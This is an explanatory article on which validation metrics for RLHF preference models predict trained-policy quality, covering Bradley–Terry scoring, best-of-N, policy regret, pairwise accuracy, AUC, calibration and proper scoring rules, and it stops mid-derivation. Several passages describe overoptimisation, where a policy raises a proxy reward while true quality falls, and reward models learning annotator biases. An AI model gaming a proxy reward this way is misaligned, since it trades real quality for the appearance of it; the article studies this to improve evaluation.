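# Which validation metrics for preference models predict how the trained policy behaves

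## Preference models, the policies they train, and how a metric is judged

A preference model predicts which of two responses to a prompt people would prefer. Developers of language models use these predictions in place of human judgement because human comparisons are slow and expensive, while a model can quickly score large numbers of responses. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a developer trains a language model, called the policy, to write responses that the preference model scores highly.

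Most preference models are reward models, which give each response a numerical score and predict that the response with the higher score is preferred. A policy trained directly on preferences has no separate score, but it has an implicit reward that can be calculated from the probabilities it gives to responses.

The usual check on a preference model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. It takes little compute to measure, but it is much less clear whether it predicts how the policy will behave after training, or whether another metric would predict that better.

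### From human choices to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers collect preference data. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, often during a live conversation, and picks the better one. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without ties. Training commonly uses only the choice, not its strength. Some pairs need no annotator because another language model can choose the better response, or a program can pair a correct answer to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. The preferred response only has to be better than the other, so both may be bad.

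To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

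$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose a reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.223), or about 0.82. The model in effect predicts that 82 of 100 annotators would choose A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. In this example the loss is 0.20 if the annotator picked A and 1.70 if the annotator picked B, so the loss is largest when the model gives a high probability to the wrong response.

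Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the predicted probability that A is preferred to B, because the difference stays at 1.5. Scores therefore have no natural zero. The loss also doesn't make a 2.0 on one prompt comparable with a 2.0 on another, because the two responses in a training pair answer the same prompt. Doubling both scores keeps A ranked above B but raises the predicted probability from 0.82 to 0.95.

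### What developers do with the scores

The simplest way to use a preference model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the top one, without changing the policy. Only the order of the scores matters, so when Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, rescaled their reward models' scores after the fact, the best-of-N results did not change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard distance-like quantity between two probability distributions, measures how far the selected responses have moved from the policy's ordinary ones. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and only about 10 for N = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried.

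Policy-gradient training does change the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update to the policy's parameters makes the response more likely if it scored above some baseline and less likely if it scored below. The common algorithms differ mainly in the baseline:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, and limits how much any one update can change the policy.
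- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average score of the others.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also samples a group, subtracts the group's average score and divides by its standard deviation, while keeping a PPO-style limit on updates.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the notation of Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, training then maximises

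$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)\right] - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is to gain reward without losing abilities from earlier training. The size of the score gaps now matters as well as their order. If someone doubles every score and leaves $\lambda$ alone, the penalty counts for half as much as before. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels a common scale factor, though not differences in the relative size of the gaps.)

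A third use is filtering. In rejection sampling, a developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt, keeps the highest-scoring ones and fine-tunes the policy on them. The developer can keep the best response to each prompt or the best responses overall. In Lambert's toy example, with five prompts and four responses each, the five best responses overall include two to one prompt and none to another. Choosing the best overall requires comparing scores across prompts, and Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine how those scores compare.

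Finally, a reward model can label pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on those pairs without using a reward model during training. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They took the response the reward model scored highest as the chosen one and a response at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one. The reward model does all its scoring before training begins, so it never scores what the policy writes later.

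### Why anyone wants a metric

Frick and colleagues accept that the ultimate test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and evaluate the policy. They call this test "prohibitively expensive" and were able to run it on only nine reward models.

Lambert gives training times for a large open model, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. A DPO sweep over learning rates took about 18 hours with 64 GPUs per job. The reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and an improved version needed another 21 days on 224 GPUs. The rewards in those runs came largely from automatic checks of correctness, but the training loop is similar. Random seeds also make a meaningful difference to the final model, so a single run per candidate may not settle which reward model was better. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that a bad policy may come from a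 fault in the reward model or in the optimisation, and the policy's final score does not separate the two.

Developers want a metric they can compute in an afternoon from a fixed set of responses. To learn whether it predicts how a trained policy behaves, someone still has to run the expensive experiment once, training policies with different reward models while holding everything else fixed. *EnGRICH* (2026) is a recent example. Its four training runs shared the same prompts, starting policy, settings and generation budget, so only the frozen reward model differed, and its evaluators were independent of the reward models.

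*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used a policy of only half a billion parameters so that any improvement would come from the reward model and not from the policy's own abilities. A small policy also takes less compute. But Razin and colleagues proved, for a simplified type of policy, that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy, so a ranking of reward models from a tiny policy may not hold for a large one.

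### Ranking, probability and usefulness

"Is this reward model good?" runs together three things that can come apart.

One question is whether the scores put responses in the right order. Another is whether the probabilities are right, meaning that among all pairs where the model predicts 82%, people choose the favoured response about 82% of the time. The earlier example shows the difference, because doubling the scores leaves the order unchanged but raises the 82% prediction to 95%, which is wrong if 82% was correct.

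Developers ultimately care whether acting on a reward model's scores helps, and good ranking does not guarantee that it will. Suppose a reward model scores 16 responses to one prompt, ordering 15 of them perfectly but placing the worst response at the top. It gets 105 of the 120 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, and best-of-16 returns the worst response every time. The example is contrived, but selection and training both favor high-scoring responses, so a few errors at the top of the scale can do a lot of damage.

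The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists different RLHF metrics for different purposes: calibration error for the reward model's probabilities, human win rate for real improvement, and the reward model's own score as a sign of training progress "but not sufficient". Benchmarks, however, still evaluate reward models mainly by ranking accuracy, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026).

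### Policy regret

Usefulness needs a definition before anyone can predict it. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy's responses, where the true reward is the quality that the preference model is supposed to track. Wen and colleagues define the regret of a policy trained on an imperfect reward model as

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \frac{J_{\max} - J(\pi)}{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}$$

Here $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average true reward that any policy can reach within a given KL divergence of the starting model. A regret of 0 means that training on the imperfect reward lost no true reward, and a regret of 1 means that the policy is as bad as the KL limit allows.

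Nobody can search over all policies, so Wen and colleagues compute a stand-in. They train one policy on the imperfect reward model and another, with identical settings, on the true reward, then divide the first policy's gain over the starting model by the second's. If the starting model earns 1.0, the policy trained on the true reward earns 3.0 and the policy trained on the imperfect one earns 2.5, the ratio is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75, meaning that a quarter of the available gain was lost. They call this the "normalised drop ratio", a slightly unfortunate name because a higher value means a smaller drop. A negative value means that training left the policy worse than it started.

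### A second reward model in place of the true reward

All of this requires the true reward, which nobody has for human preferences. People could judge every policy at every stage of training, but Gao and colleagues did not use this approach because each estimate of a preference probability takes many labels, the effects are small, and fitting a curve takes many measurements.

Gao and colleagues solved this by using a large reward model in place of humans. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels, kept the rest for testing, and then optimised policies against the proxies. Because the gold model can score any response at almost no cost, they could track the true reward throughout optimisation. It rose at first and later fell while the proxy's score kept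 climbing, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses the method, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the true reward for the other nine, which gave them 90 pairs of true and proxy reward.

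This convenience has drawbacks. All ten of Wen and colleagues' models started from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, so if they share a bias, such as one toward long answers, the "true" reward shares it too and the experiment cannot detect it. The labels can also be unrealistically clean. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so a pair on which people would split 55 to 45 got the same label as a pair on which everyone would agree. They note that this left their proxies' probabilities miscalibrated, and they corrected for it afterwards. This matters a great deal for any question about probabilities. Some of Aouad and colleagues' experiments avoid the problem by drawing noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry formula.

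Frick and colleagues instead had people judge the policies. They put the nine trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models, and gathered 12,190 votes in six days for these policies and a few baseline models. The votes are real human preferences, but all nine policies came from one starting model and one training method.

### Correlation and selection regret

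Suppose someone has several reward models, a metric's score for each, and the quality of the policy each one produced. There are two natural ways to judge the metric.

The usual way to judge a metric is to measure how well its values correlate, across reward models, with the quality of the trained policies. *R-Align* (2026), for instance, used the Pearson coefficient, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line. Other papers use Spearman's coefficient, which compares only the rank orders.

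The alternative is to measure how much policy quality a developer loses by picking the reward model with the highest value on the metric. This loss, called selection regret, is the quality of the best policy in the set minus the quality of the policy trained with the chosen reward model. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where researchers must choose among policies without trying them out. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reported Spearman's correlation alongside "regret at k", the loss that remains if one can try the top k candidates and keep the best. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also defined both measures and treated regret as the final test of whether selection works.

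An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Five reward models are each used to train a policy, and two metrics rank the reward models.

| Reward model | Policy's win rate | Rank by metric X | Rank by metric Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 55% | 1 | 5 |
| C | 54% | 3 | 4 |
| D | 53% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 52% | 5 | 2 |

Metric X has a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with policy quality, but a developer who follows it chooses B and loses 15 percentage points. Metric Y has a correlation of zero, but its selection regret is also zero. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) divides regret by the gap between the best and worst candidates, which makes X's regret 15/18, or 0.83. A developer who could do two training runs would find A with either metric.

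This evidence is too weak to justify preferring Y, since selection regret depends on a single pick and Y may have done well by chance. Selection regret becomes informative when averaged over many sets of candidates. Wen and colleagues do something close to this. For each choice of true reward, they find the rank of the policy trained with the most accurate reward model, then average the reciprocals of those ranks. This average reflects how often the pick is a good one, but a second-place policy counts the same whether it falls 15 points short of the best or almost matches it.

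Selection regret is also relative to the available candidates. If every candidate is poor, a metric can have zero selection regret while the chosen policy has a large policy regret.

Correlation uses every candidate reward model, which makes it steadier, but it is still imprecise in a small study. With nine models, an observed Pearson correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 under the usual approximation.

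## Pairwise accuracy and AUC as measures of ranking

Pairwise accuracy is the obvious first metric to try for predicting how a trained policy will behave. Razin and colleagues call it "a natural yardstick". If a reward model usually ranks two responses the way the true reward does, raising the model's score should usually raise the true reward too. How far that holds depends on which pairs are tested, how reliable their labels are and how the developer uses the scores.

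### Three ways to count correct rankings

With $r$ for the reward model's score and $r^*$ for the true reward, pairwise accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = P\Big(\text{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big) = \text{sign}\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\Big)$$

where the probability is over test pairs $y, y'$ for a prompt $x$. In practice a human vote or an automatic check of correctness takes the place of $r^*$. Guessing gets 50%. Papers treat ties differently. Razin and colleagues count a tied score as an error unless the true rewards also tie, while Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give it half credit. Frick and colleagues leave out pairs on which the human voter chose a tie.

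A stricter version of pairwise accuracy compares the preferred response with several others at once. *RMGAP* (2026), a reward model benchmark, calls this best-of-N accuracy, and a reward model passes only if it scores the preferred response above every alternative. With three alternatives, random guessing passes 25% of the time. A reward model that gets 90% of the individual comparisons right can pass on as few as 70% of prompts if each error falls on a different prompt, or as many as 90% if the errors are concentrated on the same prompts. *RMGAP* also measures whether the ranking of four responses stays the same when the prompt is paraphrased, since a model can pick the right response and still rank the others inconsistently.

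AUC requires a label on each response, such as right or wrong, instead of a comparison between responses. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of good responses that score above a threshold against the share of bad responses that do, as the threshold is lowered. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen good response outscores a randomly chosen bad one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Medical statisticians also call it the c-statistic.

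AUC and pairwise accuracy can be nearly equivalent. Frick and colleagues took prompts from five benchmarks with checkable answers, sampled 32 responses to each from one language model, and drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Accuracy on these pairs estimates the AUC within each prompt, averaged over prompts. The task is hard because both responses come from the same model. The best reward model averaged 69% across the benchmarks, and a naive verbosity baseline averaged 46%.

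All three metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so applying any strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change the metrics. *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (Cook, 2007) gives the extreme example of a model that assigns a risk of 0.52 to everyone who falls ill and 0.51 to everyone who doesn't. Its c-statistic is perfect, though its probabilities may be useless. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would keep the AUC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the new probabilities would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

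### Errors at the top and errors at the bottom

Suppose a policy writes four responses with true quality 4, 3, 2 and 1. One reward model swaps the top two and another swaps the bottom two. Each gets five of the six pairs right, an accuracy of 83%. The table gives the average quality of the response that each model selects from a random subset of the four.

| Reward model | Pairs right | Best-of-2 | Best-of-3 | Best-of-4 |
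|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect order | 6 of 6 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Swaps the top two | 5 of 6 | 3.17 | 3.25 | 3 |
| Swaps the bottom two | 5 of 6 | 3.17 | 3.75 | 4 |

With two samples the flawed models do equally well, because best-of-2 is itself a pairwise comparison. With three or more, swapping the two worst responses does no harm, because a better response is always available. Swapping the two best does more harm as the number of samples grows, and going from three samples to four lowers quality, which is a small example of overoptimisation.

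One-against-three accuracy does distinguish these models, giving 0% to the one that swaps the top two responses and 100% to the other. Frick and colleagues use a more graded measure. They plot the average true score of the selected response as the number of samples K rises from 1 to 32, and summarise the curve by its highest point, its end point and its average squared distance from perfect selection. On a coding benchmark, many reward models' curves rose and then fell. A developer who plans to use best-of-16 can read the curve at K = 16.

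### Within one prompt or across prompts

An evaluator can compute AUC over responses pooled from different prompts, a complication that pairwise accuracy usually avoids. Suppose two prompts each have one right and one wrong answer, and a reward model scores them 5 and 4 for the first prompt and 1 and 0 for the second. The AUC within each prompt is 1. Pooling the four answers gives four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the model ranks three of them correctly. It misranks the pair in which the right answer scored 1 and the wrong one scored 4, so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

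This drop is irrelevant to policy-gradient training that subtracts each prompt's average score, as GRPO does. The averages here are 4.5 and 0.5, so after subtraction each right answer has +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The gap between the averages is also arbitrary. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the Bradley–Terry model unchanged. But the gap does matter for a developer who filters responses by keeping the highest scores across all prompts. The top two of these four answers are the 5 and the 4, and the 4 is wrong.

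Pooling responses across prompts can also make a reward model look better than it is. Suppose a model scores every response to an easy prompt 1 and every response to a hard prompt 0, and that nine of ten responses to the easy prompt are correct but only one of ten to the hard prompt is. The pooled AUC is 0.90, counting ties as half. Within each prompt the AUC is 0.5, and best-of-N with these scores is no better than picking at random.

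*$V_0$* (2026) reports separate measures to catch a similar shortcut in a model that predicts whether a given policy will succeed on a given prompt. A predictor that learned only which policies are strong would compare policies well on the same prompt, but its AUC over any one policy's prompts would be 0.5.

Frick and colleagues partly solve the problem by rescaling the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1 before pooling, which raises the pooled AUC to 1 in the two-prompt example above. However, one response with an extreme score still squeezes all the others to that prompt into a narrow band. Computing AUC separately for each prompt and averaging the results avoids this, and is better for any use that only compares responses to the same prompt.

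### Wrong labels and the ceiling on accuracy

Test labels contain mistakes, and these pull measured accuracy towards 50%. Suppose 25% of the labels are wrong at random and a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly. The model matches the label when both are right, which happens on 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5% of pairs, or when both are wrong, on 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5%. Its measured accuracy is 70%. In general, for true accuracy $a$ and label error rate $e$,

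$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A perfect reward model would score 75% on the same test, and one with a true accuracy of 80% would score 65%. The noise halves the 10-point gap between the 90% and 80% models, so an evaluator needs roughly four times as many test pairs to detect it.

The formula assumes that the reward model's errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors, which is optimistic when the model learned from similar annotators. If both favour long answers, the shared bias raises the model's measured accuracy. If 75% of the labels are correct, a model that matched every label, including the mistakes, would score 100% but have a true accuracy of 75%. A score above the supposed ceiling may therefore mean that the model has learned the annotators' mistakes.

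Accuracy has a ceiling below 100% even when no annotator makes a mistake. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each response has a fixed true value and that each annotator adds a personal bias to it. The label then depends on which annotator receives the pair. If 55% of people prefer response A, a reward model that correctly ranks A higher will match a single annotator's vote only 55% of the time. If the majority's share were spread evenly between 50% and 100% across pairs, a model that always ranked the majority's choice higher would score 75%.

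Cook describes the same limit in medicine, where two people with the same risk can have different outcomes. If true risk is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a population, even a model that predicts every risk correctly has a c-statistic of only 0.83. In a population with an average risk of 10% and little variation around it, the maximum is 0.63. A c-statistic or an accuracy therefore means little without knowing roughly what a perfect model would score on the same data. Comparing reward models on one test set is safer than comparing them across test sets, though shared bias can distort same-set comparisons too.

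### The argument from accuracy

The case for choosing reward models by pairwise accuracy rests on four premises:

1. The test pairs resemble what the policy will write.
2. All ranking errors cost the same.
3. Order alone steers training.
4. The labels stand for aligned behaviour.

If all four hold, a more accurate reward model should give a better policy. Even if they don't hold exactly, accuracy can still be useful for picking good reward models if the violations are small or affect every candidate alike.

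It is hard to guarantee that the pairs in a fixed benchmark resemble the policy's responses. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the policy's current responses to the training prompts, so Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on pairs from other sources may mislead. For example, Frick and colleagues' human-preference test contains 16,038 votes between answers from 20 different language models. A reward model can do well on this test partly by recognising answers from stronger models, which doesn't help when every response comes from the same policy. Frick and colleagues' correctness pairs are closer to what happens in training. But the policy changes as it trains, so pairs that resemble its responses at the start may not resemble them at the end.

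The four-response example shows that some ranking errors harm best-of-N more than others. The same is true of policy-gradient training, where some incorrect rankings are harmless or even helpful, according to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

Sun and colleagues make the clearest case that a reward model only has to match the true reward up to an order-preserving transformation, because its purpose is to identify good responses. If so, Bradley–Terry training is optional. They propose ordinary binary classifiers as an alternative and compare the two in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and six levels of annotation noise.

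This argument is convincing for selecting a response but much less so for policy-gradient training, which uses the size of the score gaps. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, for example, measures each score relative to a reference response to the same prompt, then applies a log-sigmoid function, which flattens out at high values. This doesn't change the rankings within a prompt, so pairwise accuracy stays the same. But improving an already good response now increases the reward only slightly, so training puts more weight on improving poor ones.

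Preference labels can be noisy, and they can also fail to represent aligned behaviour. Random mistakes narrow the range of accuracy scores, but better reward models still score higher on average. If labellers consistently prefer something undesirable, such as confident answers regardless of whether they are true, a worse reward model can score higher, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't help. Checking answers automatically avoids this bias, but it requires Frick and colleagues to assume that expert humans would always prefer correct answers to incorrect ones.

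### Where ranking is enough

Ranking metrics are best suited to best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores matters. The policy also doesn't change, so an evaluator can draw test pairs from the same distribution of responses that the reward model will rank. A reward model that ranks every response correctly will always select the best of the N samples, and improving its probabilities or the spacing of its scores would not improve the result.

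Sriraman and Block extend this to imperfect rankings. They define the pairwise error $\varepsilon$ as the rate at which the reward model and the true reward disagree on pairs of the policy's own responses. They reject mean squared error because multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes it but doesn't change which response best-of-N selects. They measure success by the win rate, which is how often the selected response beats an ordinary response from the same policy.

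The proof uses the fact that best-of-N can make any response at most N times as likely as it was before. Disagreements that affect a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary comparisons can therefore affect at most a share $N\varepsilon$ of comparisons involving the selected response. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N falls short of any other policy's win rate by at most about $N\varepsilon$, up to constants and a logarithmic factor, plus a term for good responses that N samples are unlikely to contain. Raising N increases the first term and shrinks the second, so an intermediate N works best. They also prove that, in the worst case, no other method using the same samples and scores can beat a well-tuned best-of-N by more than a logarithmic factor.

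This justifies pairwise accuracy, but only weakly at ordinary error rates. With an error of 0.1% and N = 16, the bound $N\varepsilon$ is 1.6%, which is reassuring. With an error of 10%, the bound is 160%, which provides no information because a win rate can't fall by more than 100 percentage points.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to average true reward. Suppose one response in 100 is disastrous, and the reward model scores it above everything else but ranks all other pairs correctly. Its pairwise accuracy is 98%. Best-of-4 then returns a disastrous response to about 4% of prompts. The win rate is 77%, only slightly below the 80% achieved with a perfect reward model, but the loss in average true reward depends on how bad the disastrous responses are. Sriraman and Block prefer win rate because people only provide comparisons, and a numerical true reward may not exist beyond the order those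 comparisons imply. Their preference is reasonable for everyday answers, but a developer worried about rare harmful responses needs to know how much worse they are.

### The clinical debate over AUC

Medical statisticians have had a similar argument about the c-statistic, which *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* describes as the primary metric for diagnostic tests and risk models for many years. Cook argued that it is too insensitive to choose between models. In data on 26,901 women followed for about ten years, a model of cardiovascular risk using age alone had a c-statistic of 0.70. Adding LDL cholesterol, a well-established risk factor, raised it only to 0.71. Adding HDL cholesterol to a model that already included age, blood pressure, smoking and total cholesterol raised it from 0.77 to 0.78. But adding HDL also moved about a third of the women at intermediate risk into a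 different risk category. Across the whole study, 1,920 women changed category, and the new estimate was more accurate for all but 6 of them. Doctors base treatment on these categories, so adding HDL could have changed many treatment decisions even though it hardly changed the c-statistic.

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, objected more fundamentally that AUC weighs errors differently for different classifiers. Turning scores into decisions requires a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If this relative severity is unknown, one can average the loss over a range of plausible values. Hand showed that AUC is equivalent to such an average, but that the weight on each value depends on the classifier's own scores. Comparing two classifiers by AUC can then amount to assuming that missing a cancer is worse when one classifier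 does it than when the other does. Hand proposed the H-measure, which uses the same weights for every classifier, and which Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) describe as widely adopted.

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied that AUC is coherent as a measure of ranking, since the chance that a good case outscores a bad one does not depend on costs. They also traced Hand's result to his assumption that people always choose the optimal threshold. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen case, and all cost ratios are equally likely, expected loss falls linearly as AUC rises, with the same weights for every classifier.

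In their rejoinder, *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve…*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) conceded that AUC is coherent when the task is to select a fixed share of cases, as in a screening programme with limited places. But using AUC then means treating every share, from almost none of the cases to almost all of them, as equally likely, which they consider unrealistic.

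Their objection applies to reward models because best-of-N also selects a fixed share of responses. With N = 16 it keeps about 6%, while half the weight in AUC goes to cutoffs that keep more than 50%, which best-of-N never does. AUC is a legitimate measure of ranking, but it gives most of its weight to parts of the ranking a developer won't use. A best-of-K curve is more relevant whenever the developer knows roughly how many samples the policy will draw.

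Clinical researchers largely still use AUC but don't rely on it alone. *Assessing the performance of prediction models* (Steyerberg, Vickers, Cook and colleagues, 2010) presents the c-statistic alongside the Brier score for overall performance and separate tests of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures and concluded that "there are no grounds to call AUROC [AUC] misleading". They still recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome. They add that no AUC is high enough by itself to show that a model is useful.

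## Calibration and proper scores as measures of probability

Pairwise accuracy and AUC do not measure whether a reward model's probabilities are right. Suppose annotators split 70% to 30% on every pair in a test set, and two reward models always favour the majority's choice. One gives that choice a probability of 0.70 and the other gives it 0.99. Each matches a single annotator's vote on 70% of pairs, so their accuracy is the same. But annotators reject the favoured response 30% of the time, and the second model predicts that they will reject it 1% of the time.

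Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The 0.70 model is calibrated and the 0.99 model is not.

### The calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the observed frequency of an event against its predicted probability. A calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. If the predictions are too extreme, the curve is flatter than the diagonal. For example, the 0.99 model's predictions of 0.99 and 0.01 correspond to observed frequencies of 0.70 and 0.30.

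Clinical researchers summarise the curve with two numbers from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predictions:

$$\log\frac{f}{1-f} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability and $f$ is the event's true probability. The calibration slope $b$ should be 1. A slope below 1 suggests that predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 suggests that they are too moderate (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). The intercept $a$, which statisticians usually estimate with the slope fixed at 1, should be 0. A negative intercept means that the model generally overestimates the event's probability.

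For a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds on the right-hand side are the score gap $r_A - r_B$, so the slope is the factor by which one should multiply every gap. Doubling a calibrated model's scores gives a slope of 0.5. The 0.99 model has a score gap of 4.60, but the observed frequencies imply a gap of 0.85, so its slope is 0.18.

Van Calster and colleagues give the medical example of a model of coronary artery disease developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres. On 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, it had a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its predicted risks were too high and too extreme. Neither problem could be detected from its AUC, which was 0.69.

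They also distinguish four levels of calibration. Mean calibration only requires the average prediction to match the overall event rate. Weak calibration requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and moderate calibration requires the whole curve to lie on the diagonal. Strong calibration requires the right probability for every combination of predictor values, which they consider utopian. A curve can cross above and below the diagonal and still have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so it is worth plotting when there are enough data. One suggested minimum is 200 cases with the event and 200 without.

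Machine learning researchers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and average the gap between prediction and outcome:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|f_m - \bar{p}_m\right|$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, $\bar{p}_m$ is their average and $f_m$ is the observed frequency. The 0.70 model has an ECE of 0 and the 0.99 model an ECE of 0.29.

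### What makes a score proper

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that a badly chosen score leads weather forecasters to hedge or game the score instead of reporting what they believe. He proposed the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. His version adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. The modern Brier score for yes-or-no events is half as large.

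The 0.70 model is off by 0.30 on 70% of votes and by 0.70 on the rest, so its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.210, where lower is better. The 0.99 model ranks the responses correctly but scores 0.294, which is worse than the 0.250 a model would get by always predicting 0.50.

Log loss is the quantity that Bradley–Terry training minimises, averaged over held-out pairs. The 0.70 model has a log loss of 0.611, the 0.99 model 1.389 and the coin toss 0.693.

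Both are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the distribution from which the outcome is really drawn. The rule is strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

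$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the squared term is smallest when $p = q$. For log loss, setting the derivative of $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$ to zero also gives $p = q$.

Plausible alternatives, such as the absolute error $|y-p|$ between the outcome $y$ and the forecast $p$, fail this test. If the true probability is 0.70, an honest forecast of 0.70 has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of only 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who exaggerates in this way under his score is "fooling nobody but himself". Choosing reward models by absolute error, by contrast, would favor false certainty.

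Of the two proper scores, log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A vote against a prediction of 0.9999 adds 9.2 to the log loss but just under 1 to the Brier score. Log loss is therefore better at exposing rare, extreme overconfidence, but a few mislabelled pairs can dominate it.

### Splitting the Brier score

Brier also compared 85 rain forecasts with what happened. It rained on only half of the occasions when forecasters had given a probability of 80% or more, so he advised adjusting the scale. He added that matching probabilities to frequencies isn't enough, because the most useful forecasts are those near 0 and 1. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy gave each of these two considerations its own term in the score.

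Murphy's derivation was long. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter one, which compares three sets of forecasts: the issued ones $p$, recalibrated ones $q$, and a reference forecast $r$ that always gives the overall event rate. To recalibrate, one replaces each forecast value with the frequency observed when the model gave that value. Writing $B$ for the Brier score, it is trivially true that

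$$B(p) = \left[B(p)-B(q)\right] - \left[B(r)-B(q)\right] + B(r)$$

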